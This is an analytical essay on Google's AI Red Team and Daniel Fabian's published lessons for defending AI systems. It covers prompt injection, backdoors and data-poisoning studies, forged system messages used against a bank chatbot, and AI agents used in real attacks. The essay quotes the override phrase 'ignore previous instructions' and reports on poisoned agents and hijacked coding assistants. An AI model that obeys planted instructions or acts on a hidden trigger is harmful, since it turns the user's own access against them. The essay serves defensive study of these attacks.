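# Daniel Fabian's lessons for defenders from Google's AI red team

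## Google's AI red team and the lessons it published

Daniel Fabian heads Google's red teams, the employees who attack the company's own systems to test its defences. One of them, the AI Red Team, attacks products that use machine learning. In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) explain what that team does, which attacks it imitates and what it had learned by then. Jacob Crisp was Google's global head of strategic response. Fabian has since revised and extended the advice several times.

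The name "red team" comes from Cold War war games, such as the Pentagon's exercises of the early 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security borrowed the term for people who play the attacker against their own organisation. Google's Red Team began in 2010 as a "20% project", the company's term for work that employees choose themselves outside their normal duties, according to a 2022 Google post. In the summer of 2023, ZDNET's *Hacking AI* reported that the AI Red Team had been created about a year and a half earlier. Fabian, a former penetration tester, leads both teams.

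### Red teaming and adversarial testing

People in AI use "red teaming" for several different activities, but Fabian uses it narrowly. He and Crisp mean "end-to-end adversarial simulation", in which the team plays a particular attacker with a particular goal and carries the attack through to the end. They use "adversarial testing" to mean trying single attacks on single components. Someone who types prompts at a chatbot until it produces an insult is doing adversarial testing. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues for the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, illustrates simulation with a crime group that runs coordinated attacks to get past a machine-learning system that blocks abuse. Fabian and Crisp expect the engineers who build a product to do the adversarial testing, and the red team's simulations supplement that work.

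Google's security staff made a similar distinction before the AI team existed. In System Overlord's *So you want a red team exercise* (2020), a member of the Google Red Team explained to colleagues that many requests to "red team" a product really call for a security review. A reviewer reads one product's source code and tries to find as many weaknesses as possible. A red team looks anywhere in the company, but only for weaknesses that bring it closer to its goal, so it will steal a service's backups if that is easier than breaking into the service. The red teamer recommends having the review first because an exercise gives defenders a tested route to something valuable, not an inventory of a product's flaws.

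Google has another red team, the Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems before launch. Google describes the two teams separately in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Fabian's lessons come from the AI Red Team, which focuses on security.

### Six kinds of attack

Fabian and Crisp list six kinds of attack that they consider most realistic for real adversaries. Most of their illustrations are invented cases.

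- **Prompt attacks:** the attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read, as when a phisher adds invisible white text telling an email filter to classify the message as legitimate.
- **Training data extraction:** the attacker gets a model to reproduce what it memorised in training, such as names and phone numbers.
- **Backdoors:** the attacker alters the model itself, so that an essay grader, say, awards top marks whenever it meets the word "Serendipity".
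- **Adversarial examples:** the attacker makes a carefully chosen change to an input, such as faint noise over a photograph, and the model mistakes an unknown face for a celebrity's.
- **Data poisoning:** the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by buying expired web domains and filling them with text that a future model will learn from.
- **Exfiltration:** the attacker steals the model, either by copying the file or by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation.

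Hundreds of research papers describe such attacks, but researchers often work under laboratory conditions, so part of the AI Red Team's job is to find out which attacks can work against a real product. The team uses the attacks on the list in addition to a red team's ordinary methods. Fabian and Crisp expect most attacks on AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats, and one of their exfiltration cases involves machine learning only at the last step. The attacker phishes an engineer, moves through the company's network to a colleague on the machine-learning team, and copies the model to an outside server.

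### The lessons in two versions

The 2023 report closes with four main lessons. Ordinary red teams are a good starting point, but attacks on AI quickly become complex and require machine-learning expertise. Some red team findings have no simple fix. Traditional security controls, such as properly locking down systems and models, can substantially reduce the risk from many attacks. Defenders can detect many attacks on AI the same way they detect any other attack.

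Fabian announced the report that same month on Google's company blog, where he gave the lessons in a shorter, less qualified form. In the report, he and Crisp had limited their point about security controls with the words "against many attacks" and said it applied particularly to protecting a model's integrity throughout its life, so that nobody can poison its data or give it a backdoor. In the post, Fabian wrote only that traditional controls "can significantly mitigate risk". Someone who reads only the post could reasonably conclude that locking down a chatbot protects it from hostile prompts about as well as it protects the training data from tampering, which Fabian and Crisp had not claimed.

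The post also omits the exceptions to the lesson on detection, keeping only the opening claim that many attacks are detectable by the usual means. The full version adds that prompt attacks and problems with content may require layering several "security models", and that developers should check both a model's inputs and its outputs.

These cuts seem to have been made for length, since Google's other spokesman kept the qualifications. Royal Hansen, the vice president in charge of privacy, safety and security engineering, went through the lessons in an interview with Venables (2023), in *The Prompt*, after the report's release at the Aspen Security Forum. He kept "many kinds of attacks", the emphasis on model integrity and the exception for prompt attacks, but he described the layers as "safety models" rather than security models. In computer security, a security model is usually a scheme of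 who may do what, while a safety model is usually a second AI model that screens the first. A defender would build different things depending on which Google meant, and this is unclear from either version.

In one place the post goes beyond the original. Fabian and Crisp write of the AI Red Team that "their work feeds into our research and product development efforts". The post turns this description of Google's practice into advice for everyone else, to "incorporate red teaming into their work feeds". Someone probably mistook the verb "feeds" for a noun. The underlying advice, to give researchers any finding that has no fix yet, is sensible enough.

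Fabian and Crisp list better detection as one of the red team's four goals, but neither version's lessons present it as a demonstrated result of red teaming. The other three goals are to assess how an attack would affect users and products, to look for ways around new AI defences, and to make developers and managers aware of the risks. Fabian and Crisp explain why red team results should help defenders notice attacks early, but they give no example of this happening.

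### How the team runs an exercise

An exercise starts with a scenario. The team decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out how they would attack. The 2020 explainer also includes a question about budget, namely whether this attacker would use a previously unknown software flaw or just send phishing emails.

To make its scenarios realistic, the team relies on threat intelligence, meaning reports on what actual attackers are doing, from Google's own analysts and from Mandiant, its security firm. It also follows new research from Google DeepMind. In an August 2023 interview for Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team*, Fabian called intelligence on attacks against AI "a bit scarce" and said that the team fills the gap with its own view of what attackers could target next. Nearly three years later, *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) still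 referred to the "fortunate rarity (so far)" of real attacks on AI. Ordinary security defences can draw on a long history of breaches, but the AI Red Team's scenarios are partly informed forecasts, with few real cases to check them against.

Fabian told Help Net Security that few people can both break into a network and poison a model, so Google pairs hackers with machine-learning specialists. These teams seldom reach a realistic goal in one step. The machine-learning part tends to need more preparation. A hacker who spots a conventional flaw can usually start exploiting it at once, but an attack from a research paper often needs further research before anyone can use it on a real system.

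Fabian would not describe an actual exercise in that interview, but he offered a fictional one. The traditional red team compromises an employee and gains access to Google's internal systems, and the AI Red Team then uses that access to put a backdoor into a model. For the first step, he pointed to an exercise that Google has discussed publicly. According to SC Media's *Examining Google's red team*, the team in that exercise used USB plasma globes to test the security of Google Glass, the company's smart glasses. The second step has no public counterpart. The example is still a good argument for mixed teams, because the machine-learning specialists could not reach the model until the hackers had gained access.

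Under its rules of engagement, the team may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. It must stay away from real customer data, even when it finds a flaw that would expose it, so it creates synthetic accounts to attack instead. It also keeps a detailed log, which the defenders can later compare with what they noticed. Senior engineers oversee the exercises of the wider Red Team. Google acknowledged in 2022 that it sometimes sacrifices realism for safety, which is plainly the right choice. For example, the team can't bribe an engineer as a criminal group could, so it has to find another way in or start by assuming that a bribe worked.

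After the attack, the team writes it up as an "attack narrative" for the defenders, the product's owners and Google's leadership. Fabian told Help Net Security that these narratives help bring visibility and investment, and that Google applies what it learns to every product that could benefit, not just the one attacked.

### What Fabian has added since

The 2023 report encourages organisations to bring in AI expertise when feasible but gives little guidance on when they can do without it. The DEF CON slides are more useful on this point. Brunner and colleagues think a classic red team may be enough for a company that offers a model through a programming interface. For a company that develops models, they want classic red teaming of the infrastructure and supply chain, adversarial testing of the models, and a machine-learning red team that takes part in research to anticipate new threats.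 They ask for everything at once only when a company builds models into products. They also compare prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads, to SQL injection in the early 2000s, when attackers could type database commands into the forms of badly built websites.

In 2025 Fabian presented the lessons of two years of AI red teaming at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. Metacast's *EP230 AI Red Teaming* (2025) lists the questions for a podcast interview about that talk, the first of which is about his most surprising or counterintuitive findings. One possible answer appears in the March 2026 article, which draws on the podcast. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that attacking AI is closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people, than to the exploits that security staff are used to. A conventional exploit works the same way each time,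 but a model responds with some randomness, so an attacker can keep probing until it starts to behave incorrectly. The work increasingly consists of persuading the model to act against its own guardrails or against the user.

In the first lesson of 2023, Fabian stressed how much specialist knowledge the attacks demand. By 2026 he was reassuring other red teams that many attacks, including prompt injection, do not take a doctorate, and that the most critical asset is the attacker's mindset they already have. The two statements are compatible, since altering a model's weights still takes specialist knowledge that writing a deceptive email never required. But his emphasis has changed, and a security team without machine-learning staff has more reason to start AI red teaming than the 2023 wording suggested.

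The article also claims that the "vast majority" of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act. A model on its own holds little that an attacker wants, apart from its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An agent, an AI system that takes actions, may be able to read business documents or unlock a front door. Fabian and Crisp made a version of this argument in 2023, when they warned that an attack that is fairly harmless in the laboratory can be catastrophic in a product with access to sensitive data. The reasoning is convincing, but the proportion is harder to assess because Fabian and Rosenblatt give no figures, and a team whose mission is to attack deployed AI will naturally find most of its problems in deployed systems. By August, Fabian had moved on to urging red teams to build their own attacking agents, in *The Evolving Role of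 the Red Team* (2026).

Nothing Google has published about the AI Red Team gives a count of its exercises, a success rate, or a named exercise with a result that an outsider could examine. Google does release numbers for its other group, the Content Adversarial Red Team, which completed over 350 exercises in 2025, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. For the AI Red Team, Fabian and Crisp write that there are early indications of investments being "highly successful", but they do not define success. They also write that the team's work helped to anticipate attacks now in use, but they do not name any.

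There are decent reasons for such reticence, since a detailed account of a working attack would help attackers, especially where no fix exists. But it means the lessons are practitioners' testimony. These practitioners have seen far more of these systems from the inside than almost anyone else, and they work for a company that sells both AI and security. Some of their testimony runs against the company's interest, notably the admission that certain attacks have no simple fix, and deserves more credence than the praise of Google's own programme. The company may well have better evidence internally. Brunner and colleagues list "data provider" among the jobs of a machine-learning red team, a role that collects and maintains data across exercises on how well the defences work.

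## Locking down systems and models: what it stops and what it leaves

In the summer of 2023, Fabian told The Register, in remarks that ZDNET reprinted, that putting a backdoor into a model takes a lot of machine-learning expertise. The attacker has to modify the model's weights directly or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. But the defences, he said, are "classic security best practices" such as locking down access and having controls against malicious insiders.

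Such defences work because an attacker can't alter a model without first gaining access to it. Fabian and Crisp treat a model as a kind of code that needs the same protection as a company's other software. Many model file formats can contain executable code, so someone who downloads a free photo-rating model may install an attacker's malware by opening it. A defender can refuse files from unknown sources, or check that a file hasn't changed since its developer signed it, without understanding how the weights produce the model's behaviour.

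But the argument covers only attacks that require access to something the defender can lock. Fabian and Crisp's example of an essay grader illustrates this limit.

### Four ways to cheat an essay grader

In the example, developers fine-tune a language model to grade students' essays. They add several protections against prompt injection but forget to restrict access to the model. A student finds the model and trains it for a few more rounds, after which it awards the top grade to any essay containing "Serendipity". In a variant, the attacker instead edits the fine-tuning data, inserting the word into every essay that already has the top grade, so the model learns to associate the two during its ordinary training.

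Fabian and Crisp also describe two attacks on other systems that someone could try on the grader. An attacker could publish poisoned text on the web for a future model to learn from, or a student could write an instruction to the model in the essay.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Main control | Do access limits stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | Write access to the model and some machine-learning skill | Restricted access, plus a signature check before the model runs | Yes |
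| Editing the fine-tuning data | Write access to the graded essays | Restricted access, plus a record of every change | Yes, except for insiders |
| Publishing poisoned text on the web | A page that the model's developer will collect | Provenance checks and filtering of training data | No |
| Writing an instruction in the essay | Permission to hand in an essay | Checks on input and output, plus a second marker | No |

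Fabian's remark about expertise applies better to altering the weights than to editing the data. Anyone who can open the file of graded essays can add a word to them, so access control matters even more for that file. But access control isn't enough, because some employees need to edit the file. A company can also log who made each change and require a second person to approve it. Google Cloud lists "Model and Data Access Controls" and "Model and Data Integrity Management" as separate items, and the grader needs both.

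Access limits do nothing about poisoned web pages, because the attacker never touches the developer's systems. The developer's own software collects the pages and stores them behind the same locks as everything else. Brunner and colleagues ask where training data comes from and whether anyone can tamper with it. Text from the open web comes from many sources, and outsiders can tamper with it. A school that buys its model from another company is in a worse position, because a valid signature would show only that the company released that model, which could still contain a backdoor from training. Fabian told The Register that defenders "need to find ways to identify" poisoned data, so he evidently didn't think that locking down systems and models was enough.

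The student who writes an instruction in an essay needs no access beyond what every student has. Fabian and Crisp give a similar example, in which a student defeats a grammar checker by adding an instruction to answer "correct". Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, measured how often such tricks work on graders built from five language models. They took 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions and added text meant to raise the score. The text was the same for every question, so a student could memorise it before an exam. On average, the score rose in 56.9% of cases, counting even small rises.

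The most effective attack showed the grading models 32 invented examples of graded answers, all with full marks. The models followed the pattern, even though the attack gave them no orders. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted hand-written orders more than 90% of the time, but the fake examples often worked on it too.

Li and colleagues also tested guard models that reject suspicious answers before they reach the grader. The best one, PIGuard, caught 94% of the answers with hand-written orders and 78% of those with fake examples. Another caught 96% of the hand-written orders but only 3% of the fake examples. Even with PIGuard, the fake examples raised about 15% to 23% of scores, depending on the grader. Input checks are worth having, but they don't block an attack the way a file permission does.

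Locking down systems and models helps only partly against some attacks. An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can calculate which noise will fool it. An attacker without a copy can work out the noise on a similar model, because these attacks "transfer reasonably well", according to Fabian and Crisp. Restricting access stops a thief from copying the model file, but a paying customer can still collect the model's answers and use them to train an imitation.

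### How much poison an attacker needs

Fabian and Crisp cited research suggesting that an attacker needs to control only 0.01% of a dataset to poison a model. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price of poisoning that share at about $60.

The number of poisoned documents now seems to be a better measure than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the British government's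 AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A hundred documents were too few to work reliably on any model. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, about a sixtieth of the 0.01% that Fabian and Crisp cited. To reach that share, the attacker would have needed roughly 15,500 documents of the same length.

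Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which is the more relevant case for the essay grader. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack. A developer therefore can't count on a large collection of honest essays to offset the altered ones.

Producing gibberish is fairly harmless and probably easy to teach. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers often struggle to get their pages into a training set. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

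A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on web text containing 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". For 92.7% of such requests, the largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts. The poisoned models almost never did so on ordinary requests, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor. The most effective poison was plain prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, which is hard to filter out.

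Hu and colleagues used ten times the share that Fabian and Crisp cited, although the attack sometimes succeeded at 0.0005%. It also grew stronger as the models got larger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a subtler attack that made models favour one name over another. After training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept under 15%. Those two had only about a billion parameters, and all the models in these experiments are small by current standards, so it is hard to say what would happen to a leading one. But none of the attacks on web text required the attacker to break into a locked-down system or model.

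### Mandiant's test of a bank chatbot

Few attackers will go to such trouble if an ordinary flaw gets them what they want. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes Mandiant's test of a bank's chatbot before its launch. The testers gained remote control of the database server through flaws that had nothing to do with AI. They found an exposed interface that accepted requests from outside programs and used SQL injection on it.

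The testers then turned to the model. The history of each conversation went back to the server from the user's side, in a format anyone could easily edit. The testers added forged "system" messages, the kind developers use to give a model its instructions. The model treated them as genuine, which let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts.

These flaws need different fixes. Routine security testing should find the exposed interface, and parameterised queries, which keep data separate from database commands, prevent SQL injection. For the chat history, Daniels and Muneer recommend a cryptographic signature. The server computes a code from the conversation and a secret key, and the code no longer matches if anyone edits the conversation. They also recommend that the application discard any system message that arrives from the user's side.

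The model couldn't distinguish forged instructions from real ones. Daniels and Muneer offer ways to keep forgeries from reaching the model, but no way to fix this flaw in the model itself. Their fixes also don't stop a customer from typing a hostile request in a genuine message, which will have a valid signature. The bank's server should therefore check whether this customer is allowed to make this change, regardless of the model's output.

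Most of the flaws in this case were old and had old remedies, which supports Fabian's lesson. But this is only one case. Daniels and Muneer chose it as "particularly insightful", and their employer sells such tests.

### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

Fabian and Crisp recommend "validating and sanitizing" a model's inputs and outputs. Brunner and colleagues liken prompt injection to SQL injection, which programmers now know how to prevent. A reader of both could easily expect programmers to learn to prevent prompt injection too.

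In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an argument against this expectation, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. SQL injection has a complete fix because a database handles commands and data differently. With a parameterised query, the database never runs the user's text as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as a single sequence and predicts what comes next.

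Developers can mark part of the sequence as data and train the model to treat it that way, which makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. In one of Li and colleagues' graders, a notice placed before the student's answer roughly halved the model's attention to an injected order. Blocking suspicious phrases is weaker still, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. A filter that rejected "ignore previous instructions" would also reject a legitimate essay about prompt injection that quoted the phrase.

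David C thinks a better comparison is with a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Brunner and colleagues had only called the problem "reminiscent" of SQL injection's early days, while warning about integrating language models into everything. The comparison is good history, and David C makes it himself. He fears a wave of breaches like the one that followed when websites adopted databases without protecting them. But the comparison fails as a guide to fixing the problem. Fabian and Crisp had already identified the underlying cause in 2023, when they wrote that the grammar checker's model can't tell instructions from user input. Their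 advice to sanitise the input was sensible but incomplete.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Google's later work supplies much of what was missing. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) covers the protections for Gemini, Google's AI assistant, including in Workspace, the company's email and office software. Some of these protections make the model less likely to obey a hidden instruction. Google trains Gemini on examples of attacks, uses classifiers to remove malicious text from emails and files, and surrounds the remaining content with reminders to stick to the user's task.

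Other protections still work after an attacker has fooled the model. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and it doesn't display images from outside web addresses. Blocking these images prevents one kind of data theft, in which a hidden instruction can make the model write an image link with private information in the address. If the application tried to load the image, it would send that information to the attacker's server.

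By the following spring Google was openly describing indirect prompt injection as a permanent problem. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". He distinguishes defences that rely on a model's judgement from "deterministic" ones, which are fixed rules such as requiring user confirmation, removing suspicious links and limiting how an agent may combine its tools. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model. It also simulates attacks with and without each defence, but Gavish publishes no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how much any defence adds.

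David C would also prioritise fixed limits over attempts to keep hostile text out. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but couldn't forward the user's other messages, because the stranger has no right to do that. The rule would also block tasks people want agents to do, such as reading an invoice and then paying it. Asking the user for confirmation allows more of these tasks, but it is a weaker protection if users approve requests without reading them.

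These limits matter more than one more filter, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a malicious email gets past all the filters and deceives an agent 1% of the time, and the attacker sends 200 emails, each with an independent chance of success. The probability that all of them fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An extra filter that stops half of the remaining attacks reduces this to 63%. One that stops 90% reduces it to 18%, but the attacker can get back to 86% by sending 2,000 emails.

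Suppose a successful attacker empties an account of $100,000. The expected loss is about $87,000, or $63,000 with the filter that halves the success rate. If the company caps the agent's total spending at $500 instead of adding the filter, the expected loss is about $430, and the actual loss can't exceed $500 however many emails arrive.

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that rejects one email will probably reject identical copies, which helps the defender. But attackers who keep probing, as Fabian and Rosenblatt expect them to, may improve their later attempts.

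A cap like this doesn't suit every system. An essay grader must be able to award top grades, so a cap can't prevent undeserved ones. A second opinion is better protection. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people already mark each essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested machine grading on Estonian trial essays and want people to keep responsibility for the final scores.

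Sometimes a system's remaining risk will be too high whatever the defender does. David C says such a system may not be a good use for a language model. Fabian made a similar point in his 2023 interview about Google's AI Red Team, saying that if Google can't launch a feature safely, it doesn't launch it.

For systems that do launch, the defender's one advantage is that nearly all of the 200 attempts fail. David C recommends logging failed tool requests, because an attacker still refining an attack is likely to produce several before one works.

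## Using red team findings to improve detection and response

A record of failed attempts helps only if somebody notices it in time to act. Defenders can check whether they would by comparing their records with those of a red team, which knows exactly what it did and when. Fabian and Crisp want exercises to lead to earlier detection and to give the blue team, which detects and responds to attacks, practice at handling one.

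### From the log to the fix

Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that the red team's activity log provides an audit trail, which protects both the live systems and the red teamers. The log also lets the blue team distinguish the exercise from a real attack, which could happen at the same time. An alert that matches nothing in the log is either a false alarm or someone else's attack. But the analysts on duty shouldn't have access to the log until the exercise ends, or it won't test them.

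Afterwards the two teams compare the log with what the blue team detected and missed. Suppose the red team copied a model to an outside server and nobody reacted. If the storage system keeps no record of who reads its files, someone needs to turn on access records. If the records exist but no rule checks them for unusual copying, the blue team needs to write one. If a rule raised an alert but an analyst dismissed it as routine, the problem is probably training or workload, and more alerts could make it worse.

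The red team then writes its attack narrative, which Google sends to the defenders, the system owners and its leadership. Because a narrative gives the steps in order, the detection staff can see where an alert would have stopped the attack. It can also persuade managers who don't read logs. But a vivid account shows that an attack is possible, not how likely it is, so leadership may fund defenses against the most vividly described attack instead of the most likely one. Fabian and Crisp want "risk-driven" investment, which requires leadership to see the comparison with the log too.

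Google applies its AI red team's lessons to every product that can benefit. For example, if an email filter follows instructions in invisible white text, one fix is to remove hidden text before the model reads the email. An assistant that summarises emails or documents probably needs the same fix.

When a finding has no simple fix, the AI Red Team works with Google's researchers on new defences, and the company holds back any feature it can't launch safely. If a product is already in use, its owners have to rely more on detection and on limiting the damage until the researchers find a defence.

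Fabian and Crisp also recommend trying new techniques on old targets, since this may reveal weaknesses that earlier tests missed. Retesting a model takes more attempts than retesting ordinary software, because the model's responses vary. If an attack used to work one time in five, a single failure after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked, as the attack would have failed 80% of the time anyway. Fourteen failures in a row are much stronger evidence, because that would happen only about 4% of the time (0.8^14) if the fix did nothing and the attempts were independent.

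### Why prompt attacks are harder to spot

One of Fabian and Crisp's lessons is that defenders can detect many attacks on AI in the traditional way. Their clearest example is a model theft that begins with a phished engineer. The engineer's account logs in from an unfamiliar computer, opens systems it has never used, and sends a very large file out of the company. A blue team can catch any of these actions without knowing anything about machine learning. It can also catch someone who alters a model's weights or fine-tuning data, provided the company records changes to those files.

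A prompt attack may leave no sign of a break-in. The attacker sends an email, which the model is supposed to read. If the model follows a hidden instruction in the email, it acts through the user's account, with permissions the user gave it. To detect the attack, the defender has to notice that the email contains an instruction or that the agent did something the user never asked for, and both depend on understanding what the words mean.

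The victims are unlikely to report the attack either, because they never see the instruction. Fabian and Crisp point out that the phisher loses nothing if the attempt fails. They therefore advise layering several defences against prompt attacks, as Google now does for Gemini.

Someone who trains an imitation on a model's answers can be just as hard to spot. In Fabian and Crisp's version, the attacker opens a website that offers the same service and forwards its visitors' questions to the original model. Because the site's visitors write the queries, they look like those of ordinary customers.

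### Alerts that arrive too late

An attack that leaves many traces can still succeed if the alerts are slow. In a hypothetical exercise, a red team tries to steal a model and logs 12 actions. Seven of them raise an alert, so the detection rate is 7/12, or 58%. But only three of those alerts arrive before the team has copied the model, so the rate of useful detection is 3/12, or 25%.

| Result | Actions | What the blue team should do |
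|---|---|---|
| No alert | 5 | Add the missing records or write new rules |
| Alert after the theft | 4 | Find out what delayed the alert |
| Alert before the theft | 3 | Check whether anyone acted on it |

A company that reported only the 58% would overlook the four late alerts, which need a different fix from the five missed actions. Neither rate measures the chance of stopping the attack, because one early alert can be enough, but even three won't help unless somebody acts on them. Both rates also ignore false alarms, so a rule that raised an alert at every login would score well while giving analysts more alerts than they could review.

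An alert helps only if it arrives early enough for the defenders to respond before the attacker finishes. Suppose every alert in this exercise takes at least an hour to arrive. If an AI agent carried out the same 12 actions in 40 minutes, the detection rate would still be 58%, but no alert would arrive in time to help.

### Fabian's argument about attackers' agents

In his August 2026 article, Fabian argues that attacks by AI agents are becoming realistic. Once attackers have a foothold in a network, their agents can move so quickly that they often reach their goal before a human analyst has reviewed the alert. They can quickly read a company's internal documentation, so a confusing network no longer offers much protection. They are also good at finding weak passwords, credentials left on disk and accounts with too many privileges. Anything a company installs to help its own agents work efficiently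 will also help an intruder's agents.

Fabian says defenders are now grappling with three questions:

- Can they distinguish the AI agents that employees use from those of an attacker?
- Do their detection systems work close enough to real time to catch a malicious agent?
- Do the controls that stop an attack wait for a person to approve them?

Removing the person from the response saves time, but a false alarm could then lock out an employee or shut down a working service. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is wary of relying on automation here. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

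Fabian is more optimistic. He thinks defenders have an advantage because they know their own environment and can use every tool an attacker has before the attacker does. He is right about the knowledge if the company does know its environment, but many don't. His point about tools is weaker, since anyone can download an open-source tool on the day it comes out.

A sensible compromise is to automate responses that are easy to undo. Software can suspend a login session within seconds, and an analyst can restore it if the alert was false. Deleting data or shutting down a service can wait for a person's approval. But automatic responses wouldn't have stopped the 40-minute theft, because the alerts took an hour to arrive. A company should measure how long its alerts take before deciding who approves the response.

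Fabian also expects ransomware groups, and the brokers who sell access to hacked networks, to be the first attackers to use agents. They care most about volume and speed, so he thinks they will accept some loss of precision. He expects attackers with carefully chosen targets to be more hesitant, because an unpredictable agent might alert defenders, and the attackers could then lose an expensive tool or hard-won access.

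In his most specific forecast, Fabian expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match the leading models' August 2026 cyber abilities within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. Attackers can modify open-weight models to remove their safeguards.

### What attackers did with agents in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) less than four weeks after Fabian's article. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes a case from it that fits his argument well. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a set of agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own technical problems and changing network addresses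 without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate, which is the difficulty behind Fabian's question about distinguishing agents.

A well-staffed blue team can respond within six hours, but a company whose analysts have gone home may not be able to. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

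The case supports Fabian's reasoning about speed, but it shouldn't count as a successful prediction. Google's report covered activity from the second quarter of the year, so its analysts were probably tracking the attack before he wrote. They also hadn't seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack chain against a real target.

Most of the incidents in this and later warnings are attacks that use AI against ordinary systems. The lessons of 2023 were about attacks on AI systems, and a rise in AI-assisted hacking isn't evidence that prompt injection or data poisoning is rising too. But the two kinds of attack do overlap. Riley reports that extortionists stole drug research and a healthcare company's own AI model, the kind of theft Fabian and Crisp had described.

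Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attacker who hijacked an AI coding assistant used by a developer at a software company. The assistant then recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. Once the developer's machine had installed it, the attacker stole access tokens and spread a worm, a self-copying program, through about 100 of the company's code repositories. The attack is hard to detect because the attacker was working through the developer's own session. Mandiant recommends checking every package an assistant suggests against an approved list, which would work even if nobody noticed the hijacking.

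Mandiant also wants security teams to rely more on live records of how accounts and programs behave. This is close to Fabian's point about real-time detection, but Mandiant belongs to Google, so its view is hardly independent.

Attackers have also targeted the AI used to detect threats. Riley describes malware that contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers probably hoped that a language model scanning the file would refuse to read on and miss the malicious code underneath. A blue team that uses such scanners should treat a refusal as a reason to inspect the file.

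By mid-November Google was using stronger language. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, quotes its announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The announcement describes attackers' software that studies updates, works out which flaw each one fixed and builds an attack on it, "all without human involvement". Yet the stage Google said the threat had reached still involves at least one human operator. Google also used the announcement to promote its own product for finding and fixing flaws, which is a reason to weigh the details more heavily than the slogan. Hultquist said the attacks didn't rely on groundbreaking methods, only on greater speed and scale.

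### Britain's warning in November 2026

The NCSC, which has no product to sell, reached a similar conclusion. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made software that directs AI agents through an attack. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

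Only three weeks earlier, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements could be true, because some attackers may have used AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, and victims often take weeks to report an incident.

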